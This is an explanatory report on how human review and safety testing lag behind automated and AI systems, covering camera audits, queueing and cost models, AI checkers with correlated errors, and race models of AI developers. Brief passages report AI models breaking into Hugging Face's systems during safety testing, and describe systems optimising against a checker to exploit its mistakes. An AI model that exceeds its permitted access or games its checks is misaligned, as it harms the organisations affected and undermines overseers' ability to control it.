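# Why human review and safety testing fall behind automated systems

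## What review is for and how it falls behind

Organisations use automated systems to decide who gets a fine, to write software and, increasingly, to help build new AI systems. These systems make mistakes, so most organisations have people review their output. Oversight is any arrangement by which people can check, correct or stop an automated system. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, uses a stricter definition in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), which requires at least one person to monitor the system, evaluate its decisions and be able to intervene. Under either definition, oversight takes working time. A software owner can often multiply a system's output at little extra cost, but someone has to work every additional hour of checking.

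### Three points at which people check

People can check a system before launch, as it makes each decision, or afterwards. The Australian state of Victoria does all three with its roadside cameras, which detect drivers holding a phone or not wearing a seatbelt. The Victorian Auditor-General's Office (VAGO) examined the process in *Reducing the Harm Caused by Distracted Drivers* (2026).

Pre-deployment evaluation means testing a system before anyone uses it. Victoria began with a three-month trial in 2023, during which offenders received advisory letters. Fines and demerit points started on 1 July. A driver affected by a mistake during the trial received a letter and was perhaps annoyed.

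In per-decision review, a person checks each output before it takes effect. Victoria's image-recognition software scans pictures of every passing vehicle and deletes those in which it finds no offence. An employee of the contractor, Jenoptik, looks at each remaining image. A team leader confirms that the camera session was valid, two employees then judge the image independently, and the police make the final decision. For every 1,000 vehicles that the cameras photographed between July 2023 and September 2025, the software passed 147 images to people, those people passed 7 to the police, and the police issued 6 fines. The cameras photographed 31.4 million vehicles in all, which left about 4.6 million images for human review, or more than 5,000 a day. VAGO found that the process was working as intended, so review can work even at high volume. The EDPS considers oversight before a decision takes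 effect the most consequential kind, because the operator can still intervene in time.

A post-deployment audit checks a system already in use, often by examining a sample. Victoria's justice department retrieves images from the cameras to check the software's accuracy. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Department of Transportation's Speed Camera Program* (2024) found that the city's transport department reviewed every speeding event that its contractor, Verra, had accepted, but none that Verra had rejected. Auditors examined 195 of more than 400,000 rejections from a six-week period and found problems with 23. Verra had misapplied the criteria in 12 cases (it took a postal vehicle for an emergency vehicle, for example) and had no evidence for its reasons in the other 11. Such audits depend on records being kept, and Verra purged the data on rejected events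 after 45 days.

Pre-launch tests alone will miss some faults, however careful an organisation is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, gives the example of systems that rely on outdated information, a fault that may appear only in real use.

### Capacity, coverage and depth

Three measures describe how much review an organisation does. Review capacity is the number of items reviewers can check properly in a given time. Review coverage is the share of items that a person checks at all, and review depth is how thoroughly they check each one.

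Human coverage depends heavily on what one counts as an item. Queensland runs cameras much like Victoria's, and according to the Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025), the software made 208.4 million assessments in 2024. The contractor's staff reviewed 2.7 million of them and sent 137,000 to the state revenue office, where two people looked at each, and 114,000 fines followed. People therefore reviewed about 1.3 per cent of all assessments, but they checked every case that led to a fine. The state also runs weekly audits that compare the software's results with human assessments, but the system still guards much better against false accusations than against missed offences. That priority is probably right for traffic fines, though it would be wrong for cancer screening.

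The depth of review is harder to observe than its coverage. Two rough proxies are the minutes spent per item and the number of comments that human reviewers leave per line of code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) found that comments per line fell in leading open-source AI projects as the output of code grew. An organisation can truthfully report full coverage while its reviewers approve whatever they see. The EDPS makes a similar point when it distinguishes "meaningful" oversight, which improves the decisions, from a procedural formality.

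### When items arrive faster than people can check them

Review falls behind in two different ways, and the commoner one is a problem of volume. Suppose an office makes 1,000 automated decisions a day and a proper check takes five minutes. The checks need 5,000 minutes, or about 83 hours. At eight hours a day that is the full working time of 10.4 people, so the office needs ten or eleven. (With exactly ten, it falls 40 decisions short every day.) In general,

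hours of review per day = decisions per day × minutes per decision ÷ 60.

Now the office buys a faster system and makes 10,000 decisions a day with the same reviewers. They still have 5,000 minutes a day, which leaves 30 seconds per decision. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026) describes the same relation in scientific publishing: if researchers produce *k* times as many manuscripts and reviewer capacity stays fixed, the average time for checking each one falls roughly as 1/*k*.

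These figures are optimistic, since they hold only if reviewers have no other duties, never tire, and receive decisions evenly through the day. When decisions arrive unevenly, waiting times grow long while the workload is still slightly below capacity.

Reviewers can become much more productive and still fall behind, as happened at NIST, the US standards agency, which maintains a public database of software vulnerabilities. Its staff add details to each vulnerability report, such as a severity score and a list of affected products. They are reviewing reports rather than automated decisions, but a backlog builds in the same way. Submissions rose by 263 per cent between 2020 and 2025. Staff processed nearly 42,000 in 2025, 45 per cent more than in any earlier year, but still could not clear a backlog that had begun in early 2024 (NIST, 2026).

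*Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for governing AI output, sets out conditions under which review chronically falls behind: reviewers or their organisations bear the blame for errors, review capacity grows slowly, and anybody can easily submit more material. Once volume persistently exceeds capacity under these conditions, review becomes nominal. The condition about open submission applies to a journal or an open software project, but not to a government office that controls how many decisions its own system makes and can choose to slow down.

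### When the launch date comes before the end of the tests

The other way review falls behind is by running out of time before a deadline, which can happen even with a single item. The test window is the time evaluators have with a model before its release. If a set of tests takes fifteen working days and the window is five, evaluators can run a third of the tests, run them all less carefully, or ask for a later launch.

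More staff may help less when testers have limited time and access to a model than when they have a backlog. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026), some outside testers of AI models said they got days for testing where they had once had weeks. Researchers often had to share one connection to the model with other testers, and its use was capped, so a second team on the same connection would reach the cap sooner.

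Even a long review period before public release may also start too late. Axios reported that OpenAI's models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while safety testing was still under way. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the testing organisation Apollo Research, argues that a misaligned model (one that pursues aims its developers did not intend) can do harm during training or internal tests.

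Deadline problems also occur outside AI companies. The business case for Victoria's cameras included a commitment to confirm within 12 to 24 months of enforcement whether they reduced crashes, injuries and deaths. In December 2024, the government extended the programme to 2030. The department commissioned the evaluation two months later, without having collected the baseline data it would need, and the part on crashes and deaths is due in May 2027. The programme kept up with reviewing millions of images but fell behind on evaluating whether the cameras save lives. Hiring more people to review images would not have fixed that, but it would have helped to start the evaluation earlier or decide on the extension later.

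### Possible responses

An organisation whose review has fallen behind has six basic options. The table applies them to the office above, with its original staff and 10,000 decisions a day.

| Response | What happens | Human coverage | Human depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | Staff check 1,000 a day and 9,000 join the queue | Complete, eventually | Five minutes |
| Hire | About 104 people share the work | Complete | Five minutes |
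| Check a sample | Staff check 1,000 and let 9,000 through | 10 per cent | Five minutes |
| Check less thoroughly | Staff check all 10,000 | Complete | 30 seconds |
| Automate the check | Staff see only what other software passes on | Depends on the software | Depends on how much it passes on |
| Drop the check | Every decision takes effect unseen | None | None |

Only waiting and hiring preserve both the coverage and the depth of human review. Waiting does so only if no decision takes effect until someone has checked it, and the delay grows quickly. After twenty working days, the queue holds 180,000 decisions, which is 180 days' work for the team. *Flow-by-Flow* proposes that organisations limit what enters review so that inflow never exceeds capacity. This is also a form of waiting, but the delay falls on whoever wants to submit.

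The supply of reviewers limits hiring. *The Verification Bottleneck* (2026) cites eight years of industry data from a large system for submitting papers to journals. Invitations to review more than doubled, while the share that researchers accepted fell from 43 per cent in 2018 to 22 per cent in 2024. At those rates, doubling the invitations would have produced almost no additional reviews.

Sampling takes little effort and works well for detecting a pattern. If a share *p* of items is faulty and an auditor picks *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one fault is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, provided the faults are independent. Bodkin and colleagues use this formula to plan audits of whether AI researchers understand work that AI has done for them. At a failure rate of 25 per cent, 9 audits give a 90 per cent chance of finding a failure; at 5 per cent, it takes 45. For a fault that affects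 one item in a thousand, the same formula gives about 2,300. But a sample large enough to reveal a pattern can still miss most of the errors. If 5 per cent of the office's 10,000 decisions are wrong, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about 50 of the 500 mistakes, and the other 450 will take effect.

The easiest response is to check less thoroughly, because nobody has to announce it. Automating the check is a more deliberate response. Queensland's software removed 98.7 per cent of the assessments that people would otherwise have had to review, and no workforce of plausible size could have looked at all 208.4 million. The remaining reviewers then depend on the software to select what they need to see, and somebody has to check those selections too.

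Some organisations drop the check openly. The software company StrongDM, in its instructions to AI agents, forbids human review of code. Other organisations tend to combine several responses. NIST let a backlog of vulnerabilities wait while its staff worked faster. In April 2026 it gave priority to the most critical vulnerabilities, stopped routinely giving its own severity score where the submitter had already supplied one, and began developing automated tools. It also moved most of the backlog into a category called "Not Scheduled", which for much of it came close to dropping the check.

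### What different kinds of evidence can show about causes

Showing that review fell behind is easier than showing why. An economist can use a formal model to show that a cause is possible. *The Verification Bottleneck* models how weaker researchers can imitate stronger ones when research becomes easier to produce, and how reviewers who withdraw make the loss worse, but it doesn't establish whether this happens at any actual journal. Experiments give the best evidence of cause, because a researcher who gives some people less time at random can attribute the extra errors to the lack of time. However, the tasks are usually short, and participants seldom face the pressures of a real job. Workplace records cover real work over long periods, but mostly as counts and dates. For example, NIST's figures show that submissions outpaced analysis, but not why submissions rose.

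Surveys record people's own reasons. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company, with a response rate of 9 per cent. Far more said that keeping up with review had become harder than said it had become easier. Developers who used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty than those who did not. Newman and colleagues suspect that overload drives people to the tools, but warn that their correlations "cannot establish causation". Inquiries are better for tracing a single chain of decisions, because investigators can obtain internal papers and question the people involved. However, governments mostly open inquiries after something has gone wrong, so they cannot be used to estimate how often review fails. Routine audits help a little, because auditors sometimes examine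 a process that works. Company documents are the most direct source for an AI company's own rules and expectations. Anthropic, for example, has predicted that human review will become the bottleneck in AI development if people cannot review code as fast as its model Claude writes it. But a company chooses what to publish, and its reasons for picking a particular launch date may appear only in internal messages.

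## Economic models of what review costs

Review costs money, so a firm that wants to keep its total costs down won't review everything. It should review an item if

error rate × loss from an error × detection rate > cost of review,

where the detection rate is the share of errors that reviewers catch, and the cost includes any harm from delay. Suppose that 1 per cent of a firm's automated decisions are wrong, each wrong decision causes a loss of $2,000, and reviewers catch 60 per cent of errors at a cost of $10 per decision. The expected benefit of a review is 0.01 × $2,000 × 0.6 = $12, so review pays.

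### Who bears the loss

If the firm bears only half of the loss and its customers bear the rest, the benefit of review to the firm falls to $6, and it skips the review. This leaves the firm $4 better off per decision and its customers $6 worse off, so together they lose $2. Economists call the customers' share of the loss an externality, a cost that falls on people other than the decision-maker. With these numbers, the firm would review again if it bore at least five-sixths of the loss.

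Skipping review is sometimes the right choice. If a review cost $15, even a firm that paid for all its errors in full would skip it, and forcing the firm to review would benefit nobody. Unreviewed output is therefore weak evidence of bad incentives unless we also know how large the losses are and who pays for them.

The same conflict can arise inside a firm. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can hand a task to an AI system and then choose how hard to check the result. In the paper's main numerical example, success is worth 14 units more than failure to the worker and 26 units more to the employer. The worker also feels the full effort of checking, while the employer counts only 30 per cent of it. A perfectly rational worker can therefore check less than the employer would want. Small differences in checking ability can also move a worker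 from careful checking to none, and for some workers a better AI system lowers the quality of the final work because they delegate more to it.

*AI-Augmented Research* (2026) derives when a reader should ignore a result, verify it or trust it. Suppose a result is worth $100 if it is right, does $400 of damage if it is wrong, and costs $20 to verify. The reader should ignore it if the chance that it is right is below 20 per cent, trust it above 95 per cent, and verify it in between. As verification gets more expensive, the middle range shrinks. At $80 it disappears, and readers either trust or ignore each result without verifying it.

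### How thoroughly to check

The condition above treats a review as all or nothing, but a reviewer can also vary its depth. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models checking as a search in which each extra minute finds fewer of the remaining errors. Let *q* be the share of drafts with an error, κ the average number of minutes it takes to find an error that is there, *R* the minutes needed to repair it, and *c* the minutes that an undetected error costs later on. Checking pays only if *q* is above the threshold

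*q*† = κ ÷ (*c* − *R*),

and above it the best checking time is κ × ln(*q* ÷ *q*†).

In Lijo's example, an error takes 5 minutes to find, 10 to repair and 600 to deal with if it escapes, so the threshold is about 0.85 per cent. The reviewer should spend about 12 minutes on each draft if 10 per cent of drafts contain an error, and less than a minute if 1 per cent do. An AI system with the lower error rate therefore saves the reviewer about 11 minutes per draft, but the people who receive the work notice no improvement, because about 0.85 per cent of drafts go out with an error in either case. This exact equality depends on the assumed search process, and Lijo finds that it fails under some others. Faster checking does reduce the errors that escape, because it lowers the threshold.

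The formula also implies that an externality can lower quality. If the firm bears only half of the 600 minutes, its threshold rises to 1.7 per cent, and twice as many errors get through as long as the system's error rate is above that.

Misplaced trust has a similar effect. In Lijo's example, if the true error rate is above 8.5 per cent, a reviewer who believes the system errs a tenth as often as it does will save about 12 minutes per draft, but the whole process will take 33.5 minutes longer once someone has dealt with the additional errors. Lijo tested this on an AI reviewer that checked AI-written briefs against company filings. When the reviewer's instructions understated the error rate tenfold, it checked 7 fewer of the 9 figures in a brief, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5 per cent of briefs, compared with none when the instructions were accurate. The reviewer checked nearly everything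 or nearly nothing, switching close to the point where checking would break even, instead of adjusting its effort smoothly as the formula requires. The experiment used one AI model with explicit costs in its instructions, so it is weak evidence of how people behave.

### Why queues grow before capacity is reached

Delay belongs in the cost of review, and it rises steeply as reviewers get busy. In the simplest model of a queue,

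mean time in the system = 1 ÷ (capacity − arrivals).

If a reviewer can check 10 items a day and 8 arrive, waiting and checking take half a day per item on average. With 9.5 arrivals a day they take two days, and with 9.9 they take ten, so increasing the workload by less than a quarter makes the delay twenty times as long.

This happens because items arrive irregularly. The reviewer runs out of work on quiet days but can't use those idle hours to clear the backlog that forms on busy ones. A reviewer with little spare time takes a long time to clear it. The formula assumes that items arrive at random, that review times vary a good deal, and that the averages cover a long period.

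*Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) uses a more general formula, in which the wait also depends on how much review times vary. With 9 arrivals a day, items wait 0.45 days before their review starts if every review takes equally long. They wait 0.9 days under the simplest model, and 1.8 days if the variance is three times as high as in that model. AI assistance can raise this variance, because most drafts need only a short check but a few contain errors that slip through and later take hours to repair. The average time per task can therefore fall while the queue gets longer.

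In their model, AI can relieve an overloaded team only if reviewing its work, plus the expected rework, takes less time than doing the task by hand. Suppose a task takes an hour by hand, and a person can review an AI draft in 20 minutes. If 10 per cent of drafts later need five hours of repair, the average time per task is 50 minutes and AI helps. At 15 per cent, the average is 65 minutes, which is slower than working by hand. Even when AI saves time, the team has to use it for enough tasks to bring the total workload below capacity.

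A long queue makes it rational to review less. In the earlier example, a review costs $10 and has a benefit of $12. Suppose each day an item spends in the system also costs the firm 50 cents. When 8 items arrive a day, one more adds about 2.5 days of delay, counting its own and that of the items behind it. (The formula is capacity ÷ (capacity − arrivals)².) This raises the full cost of reviewing it to $11.25, which is still below the benefit. At 9.5 arrivals, one more item adds 40 days of delay and the full cost is $30, so the firm should let it through without review, even though it is no safer than before. The firm would do best to review about 8.4 items a day, which leaves its reviewers idle for a sixth of their time. Some idle time therefore doesn't prove that the firm could cheaply review more.

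Bartolucci and Vivo also conclude that reviewers who can judge which drafts look risky should check less as congestion rises. The best policy is to approve more of the low-risk and medium-risk drafts without review and to spend less time on the rest.

A review can also fail because it comes too late. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, compares the expected wait for a human decision with how long the agent's action can still be undone. If a bank can recall a payment for one day and reviews take two, the payment can no longer be recalled when the reviewer decides. *SARC* lists four remedies: add reviewers, refer fewer cases to them, prohibit that type of action, or refuse it unless a person approves in time. The last two keep people in control but make agents slower or less useful.

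### The model by Catalini, Hui and Wu

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, apply this kind of reasoning to a whole economy. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence.) They compare two costs for every task. The cost to automate falls as computing power and accumulated knowledge grow, and is higher for more complex tasks. The cost to verify is

expert's wage × feedback delay ÷ expert's experience.

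The feedback delay is the time until the true outcome is known. It is milliseconds for a program that fails to compile and years for an investment in a start-up. Experience lowers the cost of verification because an expert can often judge an outcome without waiting for it. But if wages rise faster than experience, hiring a more experienced expert makes verification more expensive.

Firms automate a task if doing so costs less than the human wage, and they can afford to verify it if the cost of verification is within their budget for it. These two conditions divide tasks into four kinds.

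| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| **Expensive to automate** | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

The verifiable share is the share of tasks in the Safe Industrial Zone. The measurability gap is the share of tasks that are cheap to automate minus the share that are affordable to verify.

Catalini and colleagues expect this gap to widen for two reasons. Computing power makes more tasks cheap to automate, and firms automate the routine work through which junior staff used to gain experience, so fewer people become expert enough to verify AI output. In the simplified version of the model, halving the time that people spend on practice eventually halves their experience, which doubles the cost of verification at a given wage. Experts who check AI output also help to automate their own field,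 because developers can use their corrections as training data.

They expect firms to deploy unverified systems anyway, for the same reason that the firm in the first example skips its review. A firm gets the savings from automation immediately but pays for only part of the harm. It chooses the verification budget that minimises its verification spending plus its share of the expected losses. If it doesn't have to pay for failures, it spends as little as it can. Verification also produces tools and knowledge that other firms can use for free, which gives each firm another reason to do too little of it.

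The model also includes forces that favor more verification. A firm that is liable for at least some of the harm has more reason to verify as it deploys more systems. Stricter liability raises its verification budget, and better monitoring tools or simulated practice for junior staff lower the cost of verifying. Catalini favors such measures over limiting AI to assisting human workers because, according to MIT Sloan, he thinks competitive pressure would make those limits unlikely to hold.

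### Problems with the measurability gap

The gap is a difference between two totals, so it doesn't show whether people can verify the tasks that firms automate. For example, an economy might have ten tasks and three ways costs could fall.

| Case | Cheap to automate | Affordable to verify | Gap | Automated but unverified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Tasks 1–5 | Tasks 6–10 | 0 | 5 tasks |
| B | Tasks 1–5 | Tasks 1–5 | 0 | None |
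| C | Tasks 1–10 | Tasks 6–10 | 5 tasks | 5 tasks |

The gap is zero in both A and B, even though people can verify all of the automated work in B and none of it in A. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge that the gap is a net figure, and that the risk comes from tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify (the last column). Yet in their equation for how AI systems drift away from what people intend, the drift depends only on the gap, so it is zero in case A.

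Catalini and colleagues defend the gap as an approximation for an economy in which automation spreads faster than verification. The approximation becomes exact once firms can automate everything, as in case C. Until then, the last column is the better measure. The verifiable share also needs care, because its formula counts tasks that no one has automated. In case B it is 50 per cent, even though people can verify all of the automated work. Catalini and colleagues therefore reinterpret it as a share of deployed work when they calculate risk.

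A more serious weakness is how the model treats the feedback delay. Catalini and colleagues multiply the wage by the whole delay because they think a firm pays an expert to take responsibility until the outcome is known. That may accurately describe a partner in a venture capital fund. But a radiologist can check a scan in minutes, even if the patient's outcome takes years to emerge, and the hospital pays for the minutes. If most review is like this, the model greatly overstates what verification costs for tasks with long feedback delays.

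The verification budget is also the same for every task. Under the condition at the start of this section, the most a firm should pay for a check is the error rate times the loss times the detection rate, and that amount is very different for a film recommendation and a cancer diagnosis. A single budget makes expensive checks look unaffordable even when the potential loss would justify them.

### Is checking cheaper than doing the work?

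When checking takes far fewer resources than doing the work, as it clearly does in some fields, review can absorb a large increase in output before it becomes a bottleneck. Catalini and colleagues give the examples of mathematical proofs and protein structures, where people can confirm an answer without retracing how the machine found it. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) argues that checkers that are accurate, hard to fool and need few resources exist only in formal domains such as proofs, running programs and games.

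The best measurements for ordinary professional work come from OpenAI. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) collected tasks from 44 occupations and had experts compare AI output with human work. On a set of 220 tasks, experts took an average of 404 minutes to do a task themselves and 109 minutes to review an AI version. Review took about a quarter as long, which is a modest saving.

GPT-5 produced its output at 1/474 of the human cost. If an expert reviewed each attempt and redid the task whenever the AI version was worse than the human one, the cost advantage shrank to a factor of 1.18. With the older GPT-4o, the same procedure cost more than not using AI at all. Better models need fewer redos, but their output still takes time to review. Lijo calculates that if an expert still spends 109 minutes on every output, even a flawless model with GPT-5's speed would make the work only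 3.6 times as fast. These figures rely on the experts' own estimates of how long the tasks took them, and on review times from graders who were comparing several versions, which may take longer than approving one.

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) argues that checking must grow with output, because any meaningful check inspects at least some fraction of the work, and because people need experience in proportion to the output before they know how far to trust a system. Lijo's model is more hopeful on the second point. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a system's error rate is below 0.85 per cent, a firm needs to check 352 drafts and find no errors, whether it goes on to produce a thousand drafts or a million. But this result holds only for one system and one kind of task, so a firm that replaces its model every few months would have to repeat the checks each time.

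### Using AI to check AI

The obvious way to lower the cost of checking is to have AI do it. The following table adds an AI checker to the original example, in which the firm bears the whole $2,000 loss. The checker costs 10 cents per decision and catches 30 per cent of errors. The table ignores false alarms and assumes that human reviewers still catch 60 per cent of the errors the checker misses.

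| Policy | Decisions wrong after checks | Cost of checks | Expected loss | Total per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 1% | $0 | $20.00 | $20.00 |
| Human only | 0.4% | $10.00 | $8.00 | $18.00 |
| AI only | 0.7% | $0.10 | $14.00 | $14.10 |
| AI, then human | 0.28% | $10.10 | $5.60 | $15.70 |

The AI checker is only half as good as a person, but the firm's cheapest policy is to rely on it and drop the human review, which increases errors. Whether that is a good outcome depends on whether the $2,000 covers everything that matters to the people affected.

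It also depends on whether the AI checker catches 30 per cent of mistakes. Catalini and colleagues argue that an AI checker tends to share the blind spots of the system it checks, so it approves the very mistakes a person would have needed to catch. If it catches only 10 per cent, relying on it alone costs $18.10 per decision, while using both checks costs $17.30. The firm would then have dropped its reviewers when it should have kept them, because it overestimated the software.

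There is good evidence that different AI systems make some of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that AI judges overrate models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same provider, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have made the same mistake. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine AI judges gave about as much information as 2.2 independent judges, and that all nine were wrong on 5.1 per cent of the items. Using a checker from another company may not help much. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), the errors of leading models from different providers had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as between models in Google's Gemini family. Leading models shared fewer errors with openly downloadable models, but those models were less accurate. *Decision Models vs. LLMs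 as Rubric Judges* (2026) found shared errors even between two different kinds of AI judge.

A second checker still helps when it tends to miss the same errors as the first, but it helps less. If two checkers each miss 10 per cent of errors and their misses are independent, 1 per cent of errors get past both. If their misses have a correlation of 0.42, about 4.8 per cent do, which is less than half of what one checker misses alone. Catalini and colleagues assume a much larger effect. In their model, using AI to verify AI multiplies the rate of drift by a "correlation penalty" far greater than one, which they do not estimate. The measured correlations support their claim that shared errors weaken AI verification, but not a penalty that large.

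*Proof-Carrying Cognition* raises a different objection, that an imperfect checker becomes less reliable when a system optimises against it. A checker may judge a single draft well enough, but a system that produces thousands of drafts and keeps the highest-scoring one will tend to select one that exploits the checker's mistakes. This matters most when developers use the same checker for training and for review.

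The strongest case for AI checking is as a filter that leaves the final decision to people. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) observe that confirming a specific error can be easier than finding one, so their system first proposes possible errors and then tests each one. It aims to reject as many bad candidates as possible while keeping the share of good ones it wrongly rejects below a set limit. The system found errors in published papers that the original authors then confirmed, and it helped to resolve three open conjectures in the Langlands programme, a large area of modern mathematics. In such uses, experts still check whatever passes the filter, so the main risk is losing a good idea. The traffic cameras in Queensland have the same kind of weakness.

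AI can also help by showing people where to look. Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, tested AI tools on six kinds of document work from regulated finance and calculated how much of the output a person would have to review to keep the remaining errors below 1 per cent. With a plain tool, a person would have to review all of it. With tools that cited their sources and stated their confidence, the share was 49 per cent, and the remaining errors stayed within the limit in 17 of 20 set-ups. When the tools also checked their own work, the share fell only slightly, to 44 per cent. The work then took 2.3 times as long as with the plain tool, and errors stayed within the limit in 16 set-ups.

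Combining AI judgements with a smaller number of human ones can estimate an overall error rate more cheaply than using human judgements alone. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy (2026)* derives the exact condition under which this is true. The combination becomes more attractive as human judgements get more expensive, but if the AI judge is too unreliable, it isn't worthwhile however much human labour costs.

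### Which numbers are still missing

Researchers have measured review times, the share of output that needs review, and how often AI checkers err together, but mostly in tests rather than in firms' daily work. The main quantities in Catalini, Hui and Wu's model are still assumptions. They take wages and verification budgets as given in their core model, do not estimate how fast expertise decays or systems drift, and only sketch their analysis of liability. They cite a 16 per cent relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. That fits their account of disappearing junior work, but it doesn't show that anyone has become worse at verification.

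The most important missing numbers are the loss from an undetected error and the share of that loss the firm bears. Patwardhan and colleagues leave the cost of catastrophic mistakes out of their calculations, although experts rated about 3 per cent of GPT-5's failures as catastrophic. The loss from one such mistake could exceed the savings from many successful tasks.

A firm that doesn't know how much an error would cost can still work out how large the loss would have to be to justify review. In the example at the start, a $10 review is worthwhile if an error costs the firm more than about $1,667. Lijo proposes the same approach for AI tools in general. A tool that saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three more errors per hundred tasks is worth using only if each error takes less than 600 minutes to fix. Managers may not know exactly how long an error takes to fix, but they can often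 tell whether it is more or less than ten hours.

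## Models of competition between developers

A firm with no competitors can decide how much to test by comparing the cost of a check with the losses it would prevent. A firm with a rival must also consider that customers may go elsewhere while it is still testing. Economists analyse this with game theory, a method for working out what each party will do when the result also depends on what others do.

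### A game with two firms

Suppose two firms, A and B, have built similar AI models and compete for a market worth $100 million. Each can test fully, which costs $4 million, or launch early. If they make the same choice, they split the market equally. If only one launches early, it takes $70 million and leaves $30 million for the other. Each early launch has a 10 per cent chance of causing a failure that does $300 million of damage, so the expected damage is $30 million. The firm that launched early pays a third of this and the public bears the rest. The table shows expected profits in millions of dollars, with firm A's first.

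| | B tests fully | B launches early |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests fully** | 46, 46 | 26, 60 |
| **A launches early** | 60, 26 | 40, 40 |

A earns more by launching early than by testing, whether B tests (60 against 46) or launches early (40 against 26). B faces the same choice, so both launch early and earn 40 each, although each would earn 46 if both tested. Competition causes this prisoner's dilemma. A single firm with the whole market would test, because it would earn 96 by testing and 90 by launching early.

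An early launch brings a firm $20 million in extra sales and saves it $4 million in testing but costs it $10 million in damages, for a net gain of $14 million. If each firm had to pay for all the damage it caused, launching early would leave it $6 million worse off, so both would test. They would switch to testing once they had to pay 80 per cent of the damage. A firm without a rival would test once it had to pay a little over 13 per cent, so competition makes the necessary liability six times as high.

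Customers who pay for reliability can have the same effect. If enough of them wait for the tested product, an early launcher might take only $55 million of the market. Launching early would then lose a firm $1 million, so both firms would test.

A disaster that hurts both firms works differently. Suppose an early launch by either firm provokes a strict new law that costs each of them $20 million, and a second early launch adds nothing to that cost.

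| | B tests fully | B launches early |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests fully** | 46, 46 | 6, 40 |
| **A launches early** | 40, 6 | 20, 20 |

Each firm now does best by doing what the other does, whether that is testing or launching early. Either outcome can last, so the result depends on what the firms expect of each other. With a shared cost of $10 million, both would still launch early, and each would be $10 million poorer. If every early launch brought its own shared cost of more than $14 million, however, both firms would test regardless of what they expected each other to do.

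### *Racing to the Precipice*

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of an AI race, in which *n* teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and μ, and chooses any level of safety *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

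A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the other teams. With *e* = 0 it doesn't mind who wins, and with *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A high μ means that skill matters more than skimping on safety.

The simplest case is the one in which no team knows any capability, even its own. The safety level then follows in five steps.

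1. In equilibrium, where no team can gain by changing its choice alone, all teams choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*.
2. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its score rises by ε and its chance of winning rises by ε/μ.
3. Winning is worth *s* to the team and losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so the difference is *se*. The expected gain from cutting safety is ε*se*/μ.
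4. With probability 1/*n* the team would have won anyway, and its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster. The expected cost is ε/*n*.
5. The gain equals the cost when *s* = μ/(*en*). If this is more than 1, teams choose complete safety.

Adding teams reduces safety because each team is less likely to win, so it has less to lose from making its own AI riskier. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give the following probabilities of disaster for μ = 2.

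| What each team knows | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Lower enmity always reduces the risk. More teams usually increase it, but can reduce it when teams know only their own capability. In that case only weak teams take large risks, and with many teams the winner is unlikely to be weak. With μ = 4 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7 to 4.0 per cent.

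In this model, knowledge of capabilities increases danger because teams can use it to judge when cutting corners is worthwhile. A team that knows it is weak also knows it has little chance of winning safely. When everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader wins and chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by *e*, so a leader with a close rival takes large risks. These results assume a single race with one winner and one decision per team, and the model has no customers or courts that could punish carelessness.

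### When firms can cooperate

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, written when all three were at OpenAI, ask what would make it rational for a firm to develop AI responsibly. Let *p* be the firm's confidence that its rival will cooperate. The firm should cooperate if

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*,

where *a* is its payoff if both cooperate, *b* if it cooperates alone, *c* if only the rival cooperates, and *d* if neither does. This gives five factors that favour cooperation: high trust (*p*), shared upside (a high *a*), low exposure (a high *b*), low advantage (a low *c*) and shared downside (a low *d*).

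Trust and incentives work best together. In the first table above, no amount of trust is enough to justify testing, because launching early always pays $14 million more. In the second, a firm should test if it is more than 70 per cent confident that its rival will. Raising *a* or *b*, or lowering *c* or *d*, by $8 million reduces the necessary confidence to 50 per cent. Extra liability of $8 million for an early launch lowers both *c* and *d*, so the necessary confidence falls to 30 per cent.

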